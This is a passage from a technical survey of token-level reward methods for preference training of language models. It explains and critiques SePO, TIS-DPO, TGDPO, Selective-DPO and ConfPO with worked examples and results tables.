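### Scoring unfinished responses

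A developer who already has an ordinary reward model might try the more direct method of scoring the response after each token and using the change in score as that token's reward. If the model scores "It is" at 0.3 and "It is Canberra" at 1.9, "Canberra" gets 1.6. These differences also add up to the score of the full response, so this is another way of dividing the same total.

The usual training, however, uses only the score at the last token. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, prove that a model trained this way may give unfinished responses arbitrary scores, because the preferences constrain only the score of the complete response. In the extreme case, the model can satisfy the training loss perfectly by scoring every beginning zero and assigning the whole reward to the last token.

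They also checked this against human judgment with 40 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. They cut the summaries to 25, 50 or 75 percent of their length or left them whole, with a quarter of the pairs in each group. Two people chose the more promising summary in each pair. Excluding ties, the reward model agreed with them on 50, 43 and 50 percent of the shortened pairs, from shortest to longest, and on 80 percent of the complete ones. The test is very small, with at most about ten pairs per length, so if the model agrees in five out of ten cases, the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 20 to 80 percent.

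Later results suggested that real reward models score partial responses more reliably than in the theorem's worst case. *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* (2024) found positive correlations between partial and final scores for responses to the same prompt. *InCo-DPO* (2025) found a correlation of 0.81 between the score of the first 100 tokens and that of the full response, although some responses were shorter than 100 tokens, so their two scores were identical. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) reports a correlation that rose from 0.51 after the first block of tokens to 0.97 after the third, on 50 prompts. Some of this rise occurs simply because a longer beginning contains more of the final text.

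The largest test, Nikulkov's *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), supports Rashid and colleagues. Nikulkov trained reward models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and measured how often they ranked a pair of responses correctly when given the full text and when given only the first half of each. He compared ordinary reward models with models trained on a DPO-style objective and models trained with his own method.

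| Starting model | Ordinary, complete | Ordinary, first half | DPO-style, first half | Nikulkov's method, first half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 83.9% | 48.0% | 73.6% | 63.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 90.3% | 52.0% | 77.8% | 74.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6% | 51.1% | 79.8% | 84.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 93.5% | 60.1% | 78.3% | 88.9% |

Nikulkov found that an ordinary 8-billion-parameter reward model that is right nine times out of ten on complete responses is little better than chance on half of a response. This is compatible with the high correlations, which came from other reward models and measured agreement with the model's own final score, whereas Nikulkov measured agreement with the preference labels.

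Differences between neighbouring scores are even less reliable. For the ordinary model based on Llama 3.1 8B, the mean squared change from one token to the next was 9.18, so a typical change was about 3 points. On the Bradley–Terry scale, a response that scores 3 points higher than another has a 95 percent chance of being preferred, and very few tokens can matter that much. A selector that ranked tokens by these changes would mostly rank noise.

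The DPO-style models probably do better than ordinary reward models on half a response because every token has its own term in their loss, whereas ordinary training uses only one output per response. On complete responses, however, they were 6 to 11 points less accurate. Their scores for half responses are also sums over many tokens, so accuracy there doesn't show that the individual log-ratios are right.

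Several methods train a reward model to score unfinished responses. Rashid and colleagues gave each partial response the label of the full response it came from. With enough data, the score reflects how likely a partial response is to lead to the preferred response. *From Outcomes to Processes* (2025) also trains for consistent scores on partial and complete responses. Nikulkov adds two penalties to the usual loss, one for the squared difference between each intermediate score and the final score, and one for the squared difference between neighbouring scores. Together they push each intermediate score towards the expected final score, given the text so far.

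This removes much of the noise, but the division of credit still isn't unique. Nikulkov notes that the expected score depends on which model generates the rest of the response. In the three-token example, a perfect scorer of this kind would give "Canberra" 1 point and "It" none if the continuations came from the unsure reference model. If they came from the knowledgeable one, it would give "Canberra" 0.1 and "It" 0.45, so the top token changes as it did with DPO.

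### Token rewards in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can use the same token rewards with less risk from this ambiguity. In the usual form of PPO, the reward model's score arrives only at the last token, and the other tokens receive only the penalty for drifting from the reference model. Zhong and colleagues' method, Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO), gives every token the reward

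$$\beta_1 \log \frac{\pi_{\text{dpo}}(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} - \beta_2 \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{dpo}}$ is a model already trained with DPO and $\pi_\theta$ is the policy. The last token also gets the score of a small reward model, which keeps responses from becoming extremely long or short. Since PPO also counts later rewards towards a token, moving reward from "Canberra" to "It" changes how fast the policy learns but not which policy is best.

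One argument for token rewards is that they make good responses easier to find. Zhong and colleagues give an example with a two-token vocabulary and three-token responses. A learner given only the total reward for each response may have to try all eight responses, while one also given each token's reward needs to try at most four. However, the argument assumes correct token rewards, which preference labels alone can't supply.

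In the RTO paper's experiments with Llama-3-8B, the method reached a length-controlled win rate of 27.0 percent on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 19.5 for PPO, 17.4 for DPO and 25.5 for SimPO. On Arena-Hard it scored 21.4 percent, while the other three scored 15.6 or lower. The comparison with PPO doesn't isolate the effect of token rewards, because adding the DPO log-ratios also changes the total reward of each response, and the two methods used reward models of different sizes.

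In an update from January 2025, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, who developed the 2023 token-guidance method, described token-level rewards as too fine-grained. They reported that their follow-up work instead gives a reward to each semantically complete segment of text. A segment such as "not Sydney" could then receive a single reward, without dividing it between the two words.

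## Selecting and weighting tokens with a reward model

Token rewards from preference data are ambiguous, but four methods from 2024 and 2025 use them to choose or weight tokens in DPO-style training. All four score a token by how much more probable it is under one model than under another. They differ in where the two models come from and how they use the score.

### Keeping the tokens an oracle scores highest

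SePO, the method of Yang and colleagues, gets its scores from a small model called the oracle. A developer first fine-tunes a small language model on ordinary instructions to get a base model, then trains a copy of it with DPO to get the oracle. The score of a token is its log-ratio under these two models:

$$s_t = \log \pi_{\text{oracle}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{base}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

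SePO keeps the highest-scoring share of the preferred response and the lowest-scoring share of the rejected one. If $K_w$ and $K_l$ are the sets of kept positions, the loss for the pair is

$$-\log \sigma\left( \frac{\beta}{|K_w|} \sum_{t \in K_w} \log \pi_\theta(y_t^w \mid x, y_{<t}^w) - \frac{\beta}{|K_l|} \sum_{t \in K_l} \log \pi_\theta(y_t^l \mid x, y_{<t}^l) \right)$$

This is SimPO's loss without the margin $\gamma$, averaged over only the kept tokens. It needs no reference model while the policy trains, which saves memory. The mask saves little compute because the policy still has to process the whole text to predict the kept tokens.

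In the main experiments, the oracles had about one billion parameters and were trained on all 61,135 pairs in UltraFeedback. SePO kept 30 percent of the tokens in each response. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. Pythia is a family of open models in many sizes.

| Policy | Before | DPO | SimPO | SePO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLLaMA-Chat 1.1B | 1.26% | 1.95% | 1.3% | 3.55% |
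| Pythia 2.8B | 3.8% | 5.72% | 5.8% | 7.1% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 5.0% | 12.78% | 11.8% | 14.27% |
| LLaMA2-Chat 7B | 5.4% | 7.8% | 13.58% | 14.4% |
| LLaMA2-Chat 13B | 8.4% | 13.72% | 16.4% | 17.53% |

SimPO is the fairer comparison because its loss is so similar to SePO's. SePO leads it by 0.8 to 2.5 points, which is small for any one model, but it leads on all five and also had the highest Arena-Hard score for each. SePO did less well on the mathematics and coding questions of MT-Bench, where it beat every other method in only four of ten comparisons. Yang and colleagues suspect that skipping tokens breaks up the chain of reasoning the policy has to learn.

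### The share of tokens kept

For LLaMA2-Chat-7B, keeping more than half of the tokens, up to 90 percent, left the win rate at about 14.7 percent. That is as good as the 14.4 percent in the table and better than SimPO's 13.58. So on this model SePO's lead over SimPO probably doesn't come from leaving tokens out. Yang and colleagues conclude only that training on the top 30 percent of tokens for TinyLLaMA, or the top 50 percent for the two LLaMA2 models, works about as well as training on all of them.

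They varied the share of tokens kept separately for the preferred and rejected responses, testing 25 combinations. Keeping more of the preferred response generally helped more than keeping more of the rejected one. For TinyLLaMA, raising the rejected share from 10 to 90 percent lowered the win rate at four of the five shares tested for the preferred response. They attribute this to training against good tokens in the rejected responses.

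The Canberra pair shows how this might happen if we treat its log-ratios as the oracle's scores. At 40 percent, SePO keeps three tokens of the preferred response ("Canberra", the comma and "not") and two of the rejected one: "Sydney", at -0.4, and either "The" or "capital", which tie at 0.1. Training then lowers the probability of a word from the shared opening, and no matching term in the preferred response offsets this.

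### Small oracles and weak data

The original appeal of SePO is that a small oracle, trained on part of the data, can select tokens for a much larger policy. With a 410-million-parameter oracle, Pythia 6.9B reached 13 percent on AlpacaEval 2, slightly above DPO, although the policy was almost 17 times as large as the oracle. A 1.4-billion-parameter oracle added another 1.84 points. But with a 70-million-parameter oracle, the policy reached only about 5.7 percent, barely above its 5.0 percent before training. The smallest oracles gave most tokens similar scores, so their ranking carried little information.

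Training the oracle on less data worked less well. An oracle trained on 70 percent of UltraFeedback still brought LLaMA2-Chat-7B to 13.66 percent, close to SimPO. However, TinyLLaMA-Chat ended up worse than before preference training when its oracle was trained on less than 40 percent of the data. The same happened below 50 percent for the 7B model and below 70 percent for the 13B model.

These failures are stronger evidence than the plateau that it matters which tokens SePO keeps. But it isn't obvious why an oracle trained on 40% of UltraFeedback, more than 24,000 pairs, would choose tokens that harm performance. A run with randomly chosen tokens would help interpret this result, but Yang and colleagues don't report one.

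They also tested SePO on data worse than what the policy can already write, by training LLaMA2-Chat-13B on the older HH-RLHF dataset. DPO lowered the model's Arena-Hard score from 12.0 to 10.63 percent and SimPO lowered it to 11.39, but SePO raised it to 13.63. On AlpacaEval 2, SePO gained 0.4 points, which is within the noise, while the other methods lost up to 2 points.

Yang and colleagues call these data out-of-distribution, meaning out-of-distribution for the policy. They describe training the oracle itself on the weaker data, so the test doesn't show whether an oracle trained on one dataset can select tokens in another. SePO may also have avoided damage simply because it trained on fewer tokens and so changed the policy less.

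### From ideal data to importance weights

A hard mask discards the size of the score. *TIS-DPO* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2024) instead turns the score into a soft weight, and derives the form of that weight from a claim about ideal data. The paper argues that DPO's equal treatment of tokens would be correct if every token in a response had the same expected reward.

Their first argument for this is that uneven token rewards make labels less reliable. Suppose that both responses have $n$ tokens, that each token's reward lies in a range of width $c$, and that the preferred response has a higher expected average reward by $\Delta$. The probability that its actual average is no higher than that of the rejected response is then at most

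$$\exp\left(-\frac{n\Delta^2}{c^2}\right)$$

For $n = 100$ and $\Delta = 0.2$, the bound is 2 percent if $c = 1$ and 37 percent if $c = 2$. The bound assumes that the token rewards are independent, which is doubtful for text because one early mistake often leads to others.

The second step is to work out what the ideal data would look like. At a given position, let $D(y)$ be the distribution of the next token in the real data and $r(y)$ its reward. Liu and colleagues look for the distribution $D^*$ that is closest to $D$ among those with a fixed expected reward $R^*$. "Closest" means that it minimises $\sum_y D^*(y) \log \left[ D^*(y)/D(y) \right]$. Adding a Lagrange multiplier $\mu$ for the reward and $\lambda$ for the condition that probabilities add up to 1, and setting the derivative to zero, gives

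$$\log \frac{D^*(y)}{D(y)} + 1 + \lambda + \mu\, r(y) = 0$$

and therefore

$$D^*(y) = \frac{D(y)}{w(y)}, \qquad w(y) = k\, e^{\mu r(y)}$$

where $k$ is a constant that absorbs $\lambda$.

We can't sample from $D^*$, but we can use importance sampling to estimate an average over it from real data, weighting each example by $D^*/D = 1/w$. This factor multiplies the reward in the training objective, while the penalty for moving away from the reference model keeps its usual strength $\beta$. The optimal log-ratio of a token is then proportional to its reward divided by $w\beta$. When we solve for the reward, as in the derivation of DPO, each log-ratio in the margin is multiplied by $w_t$. TIS-DPO is therefore DPO with the weights $w_t$, plus a correction term that made little difference when Liu and colleagues removed it.

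In practice, they fix $k = 1$ and use $\mu = 1$ in preferred responses, so that good tokens count more, and $\mu = -1$ in rejected ones, so that bad tokens count more. These choices make sense, but they don't follow from the derivation. Suppose that two tokens with rewards 1 and 0 are equally common at some position in the preferred data, so the average reward is 0.5. With $\mu = 1$, the "ideal" distribution gives the better token a probability of only 27 percent, and the average reward falls to 0.27. With $\mu = -1$, the ideal rejected data would likewise be better than the real data. To get the same expected reward everywhere, $\mu$ would also have to change with the context. The derivation supports the exponential shape of the weights, but the support for these particular values comes from the experiments.

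### Building the two contrasting models

The rewards are unknown, so TIS-DPO estimates them from two models, $\pi^+$ and $\pi^-$, that lean towards good and bad responses. If $d_t$ is a token's log-probability under $\pi^+$ minus its log-probability under $\pi^-$, its weight is

$$w_t = \exp\left( \mu \cdot \text{clamp}( d_t,\ -0.5,\ 1.5 ) \right)$$

The clamp cuts off extreme estimates, which keeps weights between 0.61 and 4.48 in the preferred response and between 0.22 and 1.65 in the rejected one. The method can therefore emphasise a very good token much more than a very bad one. When Liu and colleagues widened the limits to -4 and 8, which allows weights of almost 3,000, results got clearly worse.

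They built the two models in three ways:

- TIS-DPO(P) uses one model with two prompts, such as an instruction to be a harmless assistant and an instruction to be a harmful one. It needs no extra training.
- TIS-DPO(S) fine-tunes one copy of the model on the preferred responses and another on the rejected ones.
- TIS-DPO(D) trains one copy with DPO and another with DPO after swapping all the labels.

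The main experiments concern safety. The table shows the share of the trained models' answers to harmful requests that the safety classifier Llama Guard labeled safe. The models were trained on two datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF.

| Method | LLaMA2-7B, PKU | LLaMA2-7B, HH | Mistral-7B, PKU | Mistral-7B, HH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 74.4% | 56.7% | 81.2% | 63.3% |
| TIS-DPO(P) | 75.9% | 55.9% | 80.1% | 61.8% |
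| TIS-DPO(S) | 89.6% | 81.4% | 93.6% | 81.4% |
| TIS-DPO(D) | 96.7% | 92.6% | 98.7% | 92.6% |

The two trained versions improve results far more than most token selectors do, and GPT-4 preferred TIS-DPO(D)'s answers to DPO's in 79 to 85 percent of cases. Helpfulness, as scored by a reward model, stayed about the same on PKU-SafeRLHF and rose a little on HH. Safety may be an unusually easy case, because a few words often decide whether an answer is a refusal. But TIS-DPO(D) also did well with Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, scoring 7.3 on MT-Bench, compared with 6.6 for DPO.

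TIS-DPO(P), the version with prompts, did no better than DPO. Liu and colleagues think this is because the responses in the datasets don't resemble what the model would write. When they generated the training pairs with the model and the two prompts, TIS-DPO(P) reached 68.3 percent and DPO 49.8 percent. Apart from the win rates, all eight scores for TIS-DPO(P) with LLaMA2-7B in the table above are identical to those of TDPO, a variant of DPO with an extra penalty at each token, so one of the two rows may be a copying error.

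To check that the estimated weights matter, Liu and colleagues replaced them. Equal weights gave 74.9 percent safe answers, about the same as DPO, and random weights gave 21 percent. The second result may be weak evidence for the estimates, because the random weights were "random numbers between L and U", the limits of the clamp. If the range was literally -0.5 to 1.5, about a quarter of the tokens had negative weights, and training pushed them the wrong way. Random positive weights might do much less damage.

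TIS-DPO(S) and TIS-DPO(D) take about three times as much compute as DPO because they require training two extra models. DPO with three times as many passes over the data reached 79.8 percent, well below both. The weights also seem to help when labels are wrong. When Liu and colleagues swapped the responses in 20 percent of the pairs, the share of safe answers fell by 9.2 points for DPO, 4.9 for TIS-DPO(S) and 3.5 for TIS-DPO(D).

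The Canberra pair suggests why. Suppose an annotator swaps its labels, but the two contrasting models have learned from enough correct pairs to still give the scores in our example. The wrong "Sydney" then gets a weight of $e^{-0.4} = 0.67$ and "Canberra" a weight of $e^{-0.8} = 0.45$. Training still pushes both tokens in the wrong direction, but less hard than equal weights would with the same gate.

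### Token rewards inside the DPO objective

In DPO, the normalising term $Z(x)$ cancels because it is the same for both responses. Weighting the log-ratios by token introduces a separate normalising term for every state, and these terms no longer cancel. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to solve this problem in *TGDPO*.

TGDPO treats the choice of each token as its own small problem, in which the policy trades the token's reward $r$ against the penalty for drifting. A positive weight $f$, which depends on a token score from another model, rescales the reward. The best policy for this problem is

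$$\pi(y_t \mid s_t) = \frac{1}{Z(s_t)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)\, \exp\left( \frac{r(s_t, y_t)}{\beta f_t} \right)$$

and solving for the reward gives

$$r(s_t, y_t) = \beta f_t\, a_t + \beta f_t \log Z(s_t)$$

where $a_t$ is again the token log-ratio. Adding this up over each response and subtracting, we get a difference in reward of $\varphi + \delta$. The first part is the weighted margin,

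$$\varphi = \beta \left[ \sum_t f_t^w a_t^w - \sum_t f_t^l a_t^l \right]$$

and $\delta$ collects all the terms with $\log Z$. Nobody can compute $\delta$, since it depends on the unknown rewards of every possible next token. Zhu and colleagues point out that it doesn't depend on the policy being trained. The sigmoid is an increasing function, so any change to the policy that raises $\sigma(\varphi)$ also raises $\sigma(\varphi + \delta)$. They conclude that training can ignore $\delta$.

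This is correct for one pair, but dropping $\delta$ is best seen as an approximation, because training averages the loss over thousands of pairs and $\delta$ shifts the gate of each one. Take two pairs with $\varphi = 1$. Without $\delta$, both have a gate of 0.27. If $\delta$ is 2 for the first pair and -2 for the second, the gates are 0.05 and 0.73, so the second pair gets about 15 times the weight of the first. When the two pairs push the same parameters in different directions, this changes which parameters minimize the average loss. Zhu and colleagues also use their theorem to add SimPO's constant $\gamma$ to the objective, arguing that it doesn't move the maximum, although they tuned $\gamma$ when they trained SimPO.

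The scores come from a model that has already gone through DPO. If $\hat a_t$ is a token's log-ratio under that model and $\hat\beta$ is the penalty strength used to train it, the weights are

$$f_t^w = 1 + \alpha \hat\beta \hat a_t^w, \qquad f_t^l = 1 - \alpha \hat\beta \hat a_t^l$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets how much the scores matter. The next table shows raw win rates, and its second column shows the weight of a preferred token with a log-ratio of 1 under the published settings.

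| Policy and ranking model | Weight at log-ratio 1 | AlpacaEval 2, DPO | AlpacaEval 2, TGDPO | Arena-Hard, DPO | Arena-Hard, TGDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, PairRM | 1.005 | 41.7% | 43.9% | 30.4% | 34.3% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, ArmoRM | 1.002 | 40.8% | 42.5% | 36.2% | 40.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, ArmoRM | 1.2 | 29.6% | 35.8% | 23.2% | 25.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B-it, ArmoRM | 1.05 | 40.8% | 43.0% | 26.4% | 30.7% |

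TGDPO beat DPO on both benchmarks in all four settings. The best evidence comes from the two smaller models, because there DPO and TGDPO used the same $\beta$ and the same learning rate. (On MT-Bench, the 8B model trained on ArmoRM rankings did slightly worse than with DPO.)

The results for the 8B model are puzzling because its token weights hardly differ from 1, so TGDPO should behave almost exactly like DPO with the same $\beta$ of 0.1. Yet with PairRM rankings, that version of DPO had a win rate of only 34.8 percent on AlpacaEval 2, nine points below TGDPO. (The table shows DPO's best result, with $\beta = 0.01$.) Perhaps tiny differences in weight add up over hundreds of tokens, or the code scales the scores differently from the formula.

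To test robustness, Zhu and colleagues ran TGDPO with token scores from a good DPO model and from a worse one. It did about equally well with both, at 43.9 and 42.8 percent, and they conclude that it tolerates poor scores. Nearly uniform weights would also explain this result, because almost any scores would then work about as well.

In a different experiment, the choice of scorer seemed to matter a lot. When TGDPO started from a Llama-3-8B model without any preference training, its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 12.8 percent with scores from a DPO model and 26.9 percent with scores from a SimPO model. But the two runs also used different values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$, so the difference may not be due to the scorer alone.

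TGDPO's clearest practical advantage may be stability. Zhu and colleagues trained models with DPO, SimPO and TGDPO until the loss stopped falling. With PairRM rankings, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 dropped to 30.7 percent for DPO and 4.6 percent for SimPO, but stayed at 43.9 percent for TGDPO. However, TGDPO requires a complete DPO run to produce the scorer before the main training starts.

### Scores from a stronger reference model

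A developer who already has a larger, well-trained model can skip the training of a scorer. Dong (2025), in *Not All Preferences are What You Need for Post-Training*, used such a model as the reference model and scored tokens by the gap between it and the current policy:

$$s_t^w = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t^w \mid x, y_{<t}^w) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t^w \mid x, y_{<t}^w)$$

For tokens in the rejected response, the score's sign is reversed. Selective-DPO keeps the highest-scoring tokens in each response and applies the DPO loss to them. It therefore reinforces a token in the preferred response if the larger model assigns it a much higher probability than the policy does. As the policy's probability for that token approaches the larger model's, the token's score falls and the method selects other tokens instead.

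The stronger model influences training only through the choice of tokens and the gate. The rule keeps the tokens with the lowest log-ratios in the preferred response and the highest in the rejected response, so the margin tends to start out negative, which makes the gate larger. If the rule keeps 100 tokens in each response, with average log-ratios of -1 and 1 respectively, and $\beta = 0.01$, the margin is -2 and the gate is 0.88, compared with 0.5 at the start of ordinary DPO.

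Dong trained two unnamed models of 0.5 and 3 billion parameters on 80,000 pairs. On Arena-Hard, the smaller policy had a win rate of 13.4 percent after DPO. Selective-DPO, which kept 40 percent of the tokens, raised this to 14.5 percent with a reference model of the same size and to 22.5 percent with one of 10 billion parameters. Most of the gain with the larger reference comes from having a stronger model at all, since distilling a 10-billion-parameter teacher into the policy, without selecting tokens, reached 20.3 percent. The larger policy scored 16.6 percent with DPO, 17.9 percent with Selective-DPO and a weak reference, 26.9 percent with Selective-DPO and a strong reference, and 24.7 percent with distillation.

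The share of tokens kept had a clear optimum for the 0.5B policy with the 10B reference:

| Share kept | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18.7% | 7.12 |
| 40% | 22.5% | 7.34 |
| 60% | 20.9% | 7.21 |
| 80% | 19.3% | 7.15 |

A win rate of about 20 percent on 500 prompts has a sampling error of almost two points, so the difference between keeping 40 and 60 percent of the tokens could be chance. No run used all the tokens. Even if the peak is real, the extra tokens needn't be noise, because Selective-DPO adds up the kept terms, so a larger share also makes the margin and the gradient larger. SePO divides by the number of kept tokens, which leaves the total weight unchanged, and its results stayed flat. Changing $\beta$ has a related effect, and moving it from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the Arena-Hard score to 17.9 percent, a larger drop than any change in the share caused. A developer who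 changes the share would have to tune $\beta$ again to separate the effect of the tokens themselves from the effect of the change in scale.

Dong also noticed a decline on IFEval, a test of whether a model follows precise instructions, but gives no figures.

### Hard masks and soft weights on the Canberra pair

The next table shows three of these rules applied to the same scores, the log-ratios of the Canberra pair, as if they came from the scorer. SePO keeps a quarter of each response, and TGDPO uses its strongest settings for scores from a DPO model, which are the ones for Llama-3.2-3B.

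| Token | Score | SePO | TIS-DPO | TGDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "is", preferred | 0.2 | 0 | 1.22 | 1.04 |
| "Canberra" | 0.8 | 1 | 2.23 | 1.16 |
| Comma | 0.4 | 1 | 1.49 | 1.08 |
| "not" | 0.3 | 0 | 1.35 | 1.06 |
| "Sydney", preferred | -0.1 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| "is", rejected | 0.2 | 0 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| "Sydney", rejected | -0.4 | 1 | 1.49 | 1.08 |

SePO keeps a quarter of the eight tokens, "Canberra" and the comma, and reinforces them equally, although "Canberra" has twice the score. Each gets half of the preferred response's total weight. "Canberra" gets 12.5 percent in DPO, 14 percent in TGDPO and 21 percent in TIS-DPO, while the comma never gets more than 14 percent with soft weights. If the comma's score is wrong, the error therefore does much more harm with the hard mask.

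A hard mask is also sensitive to small errors near the cutoff. If the scorer had given "not" a score of 0.45 instead of 0.3, SePO would have kept it and dropped the comma. In TIS-DPO, the weight of "not" would only have risen from 1.35 to 1.57.

The problem with soft weights is that they can reinforce tokens in the opening that both responses share. In this example, SePO drops "is" from both responses, so its loss doesn't directly change the word's probability. TIS-DPO gives "is" a weight of 1.22 in the preferred response and 0.82 in the other, and the difference of 0.40 raises its probability for no good reason. This happens to every shared token with a positive score, because $\mu$ has opposite signs in the two responses.

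No experiment on these methods compares a hard mask with soft weights built from the same scores. The closest evidence is mixed. Rounding the token rewards in *TLCR* to three values made results worse, while the hard frequency mask of Saini and colleagues performed better than their soft version.

### What the scorer inherits from its training data

SePO's oracle learns from the same labels as the policy, and in UltraFeedback those labels come from a language model. If they systematically favour long answers or a certain tone, the oracle will give high scores to the tokens that reflect that bias, and SePO will concentrate training on them. The oracle can average out random mistakes over many pairs, but it has no independent information to correct a consistent bias. It must also have the same vocabulary as the policy, so Yang and colleagues took both models from the same family in each experiment.

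TIS-DPO(S) and TIS-DPO(D) have the same weakness, and the fine-tuned pair in TIS-DPO(S) may pick up any difference in style between preferred and rejected responses. The DPO-trained pair also has a position bias, with the average weight rising towards the end of long responses, both preferred and rejected. Liu and colleagues think this is because the models have more context there, and they tried a factor that shrinks later weights. Qi and colleagues, by contrast, found that DPO changes a model's predictions most at the start of a response. TIS-DPO(P) doesn't learn from the labels, so its weights depend on what the model associates with words like "harmless".

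In the main experiments, TGDPO's scorer is trained on answers that the policy generated and PairRM or ArmoRM ranked. If the ranking model overrates common words or long answers, the error affects both the labels and the token weights. In Selective-DPO, the scores reflect everything the larger, stronger model learned, most of which is unrelated to the preference data. A token can rank high because that model encodes more facts, or merely because it punctuates differently. Dong doesn't name the models, so nobody else can check which of these differences the scores mostly measure.

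## Selecting tokens without an outside scorer

Several selectors compute token weights using only signals that preference training already produces, which avoids a separate scorer and its mistakes. DPO computes the probability of every token in both responses under the policy and the reference model, and the networks' internal states and gradients are also available. AttentionPO also needs no additional model, but it has to prompt the reference model as a judge. These selectors still depend on outside judgment for the preference labels, which came from reward models or other language models in many of the experiments below.

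### ConfPO

ConfPO, the method of Yoon and colleagues, keeps the tokens that the policy finds hard to predict. For each response, it averages the policy's probabilities over all the tokens:

$$\tau = \frac{1}{|y|} \sum_t \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

ConfPO keeps a token if its probability is no higher than $\tau$. The loss is the same as SePO's, with SimPO's margin $\gamma$ added. Training already computes the token probabilities, so the selection adds no forward passes. ConfPO repeats the selection at every step, so the mask changes with the policy. In two of the experiments, it kept about 40 percent of the tokens at the start of training and 45 to 49 percent at the end.

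The next table applies the rule to the preferred response of the Canberra pair, with a new set of invented probabilities.

| Token | Probability | Log-probability | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.90 | -0.11 | No |
| capital | 0.80 | -0.22 | No |
| is | 0.95 | -0.05 | No |
| Canberra | 0.60 | -0.51 | Yes |
| , | 0.30 | -1.20 | Yes |
| not | 0.20 | -1.61 | Yes |
| Sydney | 0.70 | -0.36 | No |
| . | 0.90 | -0.11 | No |
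| Average | 0.669 | -0.52 | |

The three kept tokens account for 80 percent of this response's SimPO score, because their log-probabilities are the most negative. ConfPO drops the other five and raises the coefficient of each kept token from 1/8 to 1/3.

"Canberra" is close to the threshold. Yoon and colleagues also tried the geometric average of the probabilities, which is 0.594 here and would leave only the comma and "not". They compared the options on AlpacaEval 2 using Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, both trained from their base versions. The ordinary average gave length-controlled win rates of 28.9 percent with Mistral and 28.3 percent with Llama. The geometric average gave 27.2 and 28.1 percent, and a fixed threshold of 0.6 gave 28.2 and 27.6 percent. SimPO scored 27.1 and 27.0 percent.

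Each response has its own threshold, so the rule can keep a shared token in one response and drop it in the other. Suppose that in the rejected response "Sydney" has a probability of 0.3 and the full stop 0.6. That response's average is 0.71, and ConfPO drops "The capital is" from both responses. But if "capital" had a probability of 0.68 instead of 0.8, the average would be 0.654 in the preferred response and 0.686 in the rejected one. ConfPO would then keep "capital" only in the rejected response, and training would lower its probability.

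### Why unlikely tokens get large gradients

Yoon and colleagues start from the psycholinguistic idea that an unexpected word carries more information than a predictable one. In ten sampled sentences, they found that a few tokens had far larger gradients than the rest, and that low-probability tokens tended to have the largest gradients throughout training. They conclude that low-probability tokens matter most for the preference.

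Their mathematical explanation begins with an identity, where $p$ is the token's probability:

$$\|\nabla_\theta \log p\| = \frac{\|\nabla_\theta\, p\|}{p}$$

They estimated that the denominator contributes more than the numerator to differences in gradient size. But the two aren't separate causes, because $p$ changes at the rate $p(1-p)$ with respect to the token's own raw score. Dividing by the small denominator $p$ therefore leaves $1-p$, the same factor that appears in DPO's gradient.

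This relationship also holds for text unrelated to preferences. A typing error in a preferred response would have a very low probability and a large gradient, and ConfPO would reinforce it. Dutulescu and colleagues, by contrast, divide each token's gradient by $2(1-p)$ when they compute the overall direction in which a preferred response moves the model, so that a few unlikely tokens don't dominate.

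A training experiment gives better support for ConfPO. Yoon and colleagues trained models with SimPO on all tokens, only those with above-average probability, or only those with below-average probability. All three models learned to rank the preferred response higher, as measured on the tokens they were trained on. But training on the likely tokens did not improve AlpacaEval 2 results, or even lowered them, while training on the unlikely tokens worked better than training on all tokens.

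### Results and the random control

| Starting model | AlpacaEval 2, SimPO | AlpacaEval 2, ConfPO | Arena-Hard, SimPO | Arena-Hard, ConfPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base | 27.1% | 28.9% | 13.8% | 16.9% |
| Mistral-7B, instruct | 37.0% | 39.1% | 21.0% | 22.4% |
| Llama-3-8B, base | 27.0% | 28.3% | 21.1% | 23.8% |
| Llama-3-8B, instruct | 48.8% | 49.1% | 32.6% | 32.8% |

The AlpacaEval 2 columns show length-controlled win rates. ConfPO is ahead in all eight comparisons, but mostly by one to three points, and by almost nothing for the strongest model. The raw win rates have a standard deviation of about 1.6 points. With Llama-3-8B base, the raw win rate rose from 25.7 to 32.7 percent, but the answers also became about 50 percent longer, and correcting for length removed most of the lead.

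Adding the same rule to DPO brought larger gains, from 18.1 to 23.3 percent with Mistral-7B base and from 25.4 to 29.4 percent with Llama-3-8B base. However, the scores for DPO alone come from models that Meng and colleagues trained and published, so the training setups may differ in more than the mask.

Yoon and colleagues also compared ConfPO with random token selection, a test that Saini and colleagues did not run on their frequency mask, and ConfPO did better. The models trained on random tokens, with the same share kept as in ConfPO, had length-controlled win rates of 23.3 percent for Mistral-7B base and 24.0 percent for Llama-3-8B base. These rates were three to four points below those of SimPO with all tokens, so dropping tokens at random doesn't help.

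Some of the damage in the random runs may come from noise in the score. SimPO scores a response by its average token log-probability, and a random subset can shift that average a lot. In the example, three random tokens could average -0.13 ("The capital is") or -1.11 ("Canberra", the comma and "not"). This matters less in responses of several hundred tokens, but there the difference between the preferred and rejected responses' averages may also be small.

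### Over-optimization

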